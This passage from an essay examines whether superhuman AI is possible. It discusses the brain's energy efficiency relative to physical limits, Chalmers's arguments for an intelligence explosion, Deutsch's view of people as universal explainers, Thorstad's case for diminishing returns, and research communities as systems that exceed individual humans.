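At that minimum energy per bit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits every second. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, that is roughly 7 million bits per FLOP, whereas multiplying two 8-bit numbers requires erasing at most 16. On these figures, the brain uses hundreds of thousands of times more energy than the physical minimum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has put the ratio at about a million.

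Cannell thinks this comparison is misleading, and that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a computer of its size. He gives three reasons:

- **Reliability.** At roughly the Landauer limit, a switch would be wrong 49% of the time. Making errors negligible takes about 50 times as much energy.
- **Wiring.** Signals lose energy along every stretch of wire, and the brain is mostly wiring. He estimates that reliable signalling over that length would take about 1 watt.
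- **Synapses.** A synapse represents a number by how many charged particles cross it. By his estimate, 8-bit precision requires about 100,000 particles, and all the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

A reply on the same forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that physics doesn't require any of this energy use. A computer could in principle recover most of the energy it used to represent a bit reliably. It could multiply digitally instead of counting particles. Information can also move any distance without using energy, as data does on a hard drive drifting through space.

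Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which include brains as well as today's chips. He accepts that a *reversible* computer, which avoids erasing information and so can recover its energy, could eventually be more efficient, but he doubts that anyone will make one practical soon. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computers, estimates that researchers have spent tens of millions of dollars on them over several decades, compared with trillions on conventional ones. With so little funding, their failure so far is only weak evidence that they can't be made practical.

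The two sides are mostly talking about different limits. Cannell conceded that he should always specify "conventional computation". His critics have support from physicists on the limit set by physics alone. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near as efficiently as Landauer's limit allows. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects that a single neuron sending one bit along its fibre is also far less efficient than that limit allows. But even if engineers never beat the brain's efficiency, they could still build a machine that does more thinking than a brain.

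### Using more power

An efficiency limit caps how much computation you get from each joule, but it doesn't limit how many joules you can use. A commenter on the reply to Cannell points out that the brain's power use, which they put at 12 watts, depended on how many calories our ancestors could find, so a machine can do more computation than a brain by using more power. The data centre in New Carlisle can draw about 55 million times as much power as a brain.

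It is less clear whether the extra computation would make the machine a better thinker. Cannell expects speed to be the main advantage of digital minds, and doubts that a much larger brain would be a great improvement. A commenter asked him to compare one human with a large number of chimpanzees working together at super-speed. The human would be far better at science, so the commenter asked why one brain three times the size of ours, able to hold a more complicated thought in mind at once, wouldn't be far better than a crowd of fast humans.

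Cannell replied that chimpanzees lack language. Language let each person learn from the experience of everyone else, living or dead, and he thinks changes that important are rare. A bigger brain would acquire more skills and knowledge, but wouldn't automatically bring another such change. This reasonably explains the gap between chimpanzees and people, but it doesn't show that there are no others. Before language evolved, it would have been hard to guess what a larger brain might be missing.

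### Ways of making AI that people can improve

Even if the laws of nature allow superhuman AI, engineers might not know how to get there from human level. Chalmers argues that they probably would. He calls a way of making intelligence an *extendible method* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. His argument, in which AI+ means AI more intelligent than any human, goes like this:

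1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

He uses "soon" to mean within decades. Premises 2 and 3 follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on premise 1.

Some methods of creating intelligence clearly aren't extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but, as Chalmers points out, getting better at conceiving them doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the person scanned.

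An emulation could still help engineers find another method. They could run it faster, make many copies, or test changes to its parts that would be unethical to test on a living person. Chalmers therefore allows for AI to arrive by a method that isn't extendible, as long as that soon leads to one that is.

He thinks ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. Almost every program can be improved in some way, and a learning system can get a better learning rule or more training. The recent growth in METR's time horizons supports this view so far, because developers achieved it largely by extending the same general method.

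But a method might be easy to improve up to human level and no further. Someone learning French by imitating a Parisian can improve for years, but imitation alone will never make her more fluent than the Parisian. Machines that learn from human writing could reach a similar limit. AlphaZero avoided this limit by playing against itself, but it had exact rules for determining who had won. Premise 1 is therefore a stronger claim than it looks, because calling a method extendible at human level already assumes that greater intelligence is possible and that the method can reach it.

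### A ceiling at human level

Chalmers finds it hard to believe that evolution happened to stop at or near the highest level of intelligence the laws of nature allow, especially since people evolved so recently. Some people are also cleverer than others, so the average human brain isn't at the limit, and it would be a coincidence if the cleverest living person's brain were.

A more plausible worry is that human intelligence is a *local maximum*, a design that no small change would improve even though much better designs exist. Someone who climbs in thick fog by always walking uphill will stop at the top of the first hill, even if there is a mountain behind it.

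Chalmers replies that a design can vary in an enormous number of ways, and it is a local maximum only if every small change makes it worse. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes, and each has a 99% chance of being harmful. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are harmful is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. They aren't independent in a real brain, since one problem, such as overheating, might spoil many changes at once. But engineers can also notice a promising design that is quite different from the current one and build it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping".

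Evolution may not have reached a peak in intelligence. It could have stopped where a cleverer animal's need for more food and a longer childhood outweighed the benefits, and a machine wouldn't have the same needs.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think, but denies that they could have a higher kind of understanding than people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares this to computing, where a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. People create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and he thinks this process could in principle reach any explanation. In his view, a machine could exceed people only in speed and memory, and people could use computers to make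 up the difference.

Even if Deutsch is right, greater speed and memory can make a large difference. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second. A person looking at one position a second would need nearly seventeen hours to examine that many. A machine that beat the best people at virtually every cognitive task just by being faster and remembering more would be superhuman by the usual definition.

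The comparison with computers also leaves out the difference between following an explanation and finding it. Many mathematicians can follow Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it took mathematicians more than 350 years to find one. Two minds that could both eventually understand everything might still differ in how good their guesses are. Deutsch could call that a difference in speed, because the worse guesser would eventually find the explanation too, but a delay of ten thousand years would still matter in practice.

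His claim is a stronger objection to the view that a superhuman AI would necessarily be incomprehensible. If people can understand anything that can be explained, they could in principle learn whatever the machine had discovered, as long as the machine explained it and they lived long enough to learn it.

### Diminishing returns

Chalmers then argues that AI+ would lead to AI++, which is far beyond human level, through Good's intelligence explosion. The argument requires an increase in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis* and gives the example of Turing, whose fairly small advantage over the average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

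In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that one example from the beginning of computing is far too little evidence. The early discoveries in a field are often the easiest, so an advantage that helped Turing might not keep helping. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have designed what he did, so intelligence is different from the ability to design machines.

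Good ideas usually become harder to find. Thorstad notes that American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent much more on research, which became eighteen times less productive. An AI researcher might think faster than a human, but easy discoveries would be just as scarce.

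The slowest part of a process can also limit progress. If you make nine-tenths of a job instantaneous, the remaining tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole job is only ten times faster. In AI development, the slow part might be building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish.

Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been rising. In 1960 a well-known model of population growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

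His evidence about AI itself is more dated. He argues that computing power has grown exponentially while performance, such as ratings in chess and Go, has grown linearly at best, and he challenges his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons are now a candidate, but they don't refute him, because developers also used far more computing power and effort, and the length of a software task is a questionable measure of intelligence.

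None of this implies a limit at human level. Suppose one generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, and the gains then halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. Chalmers uses these numbers to illustrate diminishing returns. Multiplying them all together gives

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so even an endless series of improvements would get only 21% beyond where it started. That would rule out AI++, but if the series started with a machine as capable as the best humans, it would end with a superhuman one. Thorstad's target is AI that is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that aims only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

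### Groups of people

Some physical systems, such as groups of people, already solve problems no single human could. Mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the algebraic structures from which all finite groups are built. About a hundred people wrote the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages. No individual could have done all that work in a lifetime, and few have ever understood all of it.

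This is an existence proof, in the strict sense, that a physical system can exceed the best individual human, at least at some intellectual tasks. Science gets beyond the abilities of one brain, so those abilities are not the limit of what matter can do.

But a research community is superhuman mainly because it has many members and outlasts them. Somebody still had to think of each idea in the proof, so the example doesn't show that anything could have better ideas than the best mathematician. It also doesn't show that one system could exceed people at virtually everything. Groups do well when their members can divide up the work or check one another's results, but they do badly at tasks like writing a sonnet.

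Adding people doesn't guarantee a better answer. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won, though he called it one of the hardest games of his life.

Human-level AI would make it much easier to assemble groups. If engineers had one machine that could do a mathematician's work, they could set a thousand copies of it to work on a proof, given enough chips and electricity. The copies could exchange results much faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second according to one of Zheng and Meister's figures. They also wouldn't need to sleep or retire. But they would tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies might miss an error that one colleague with a different education would have spotted.
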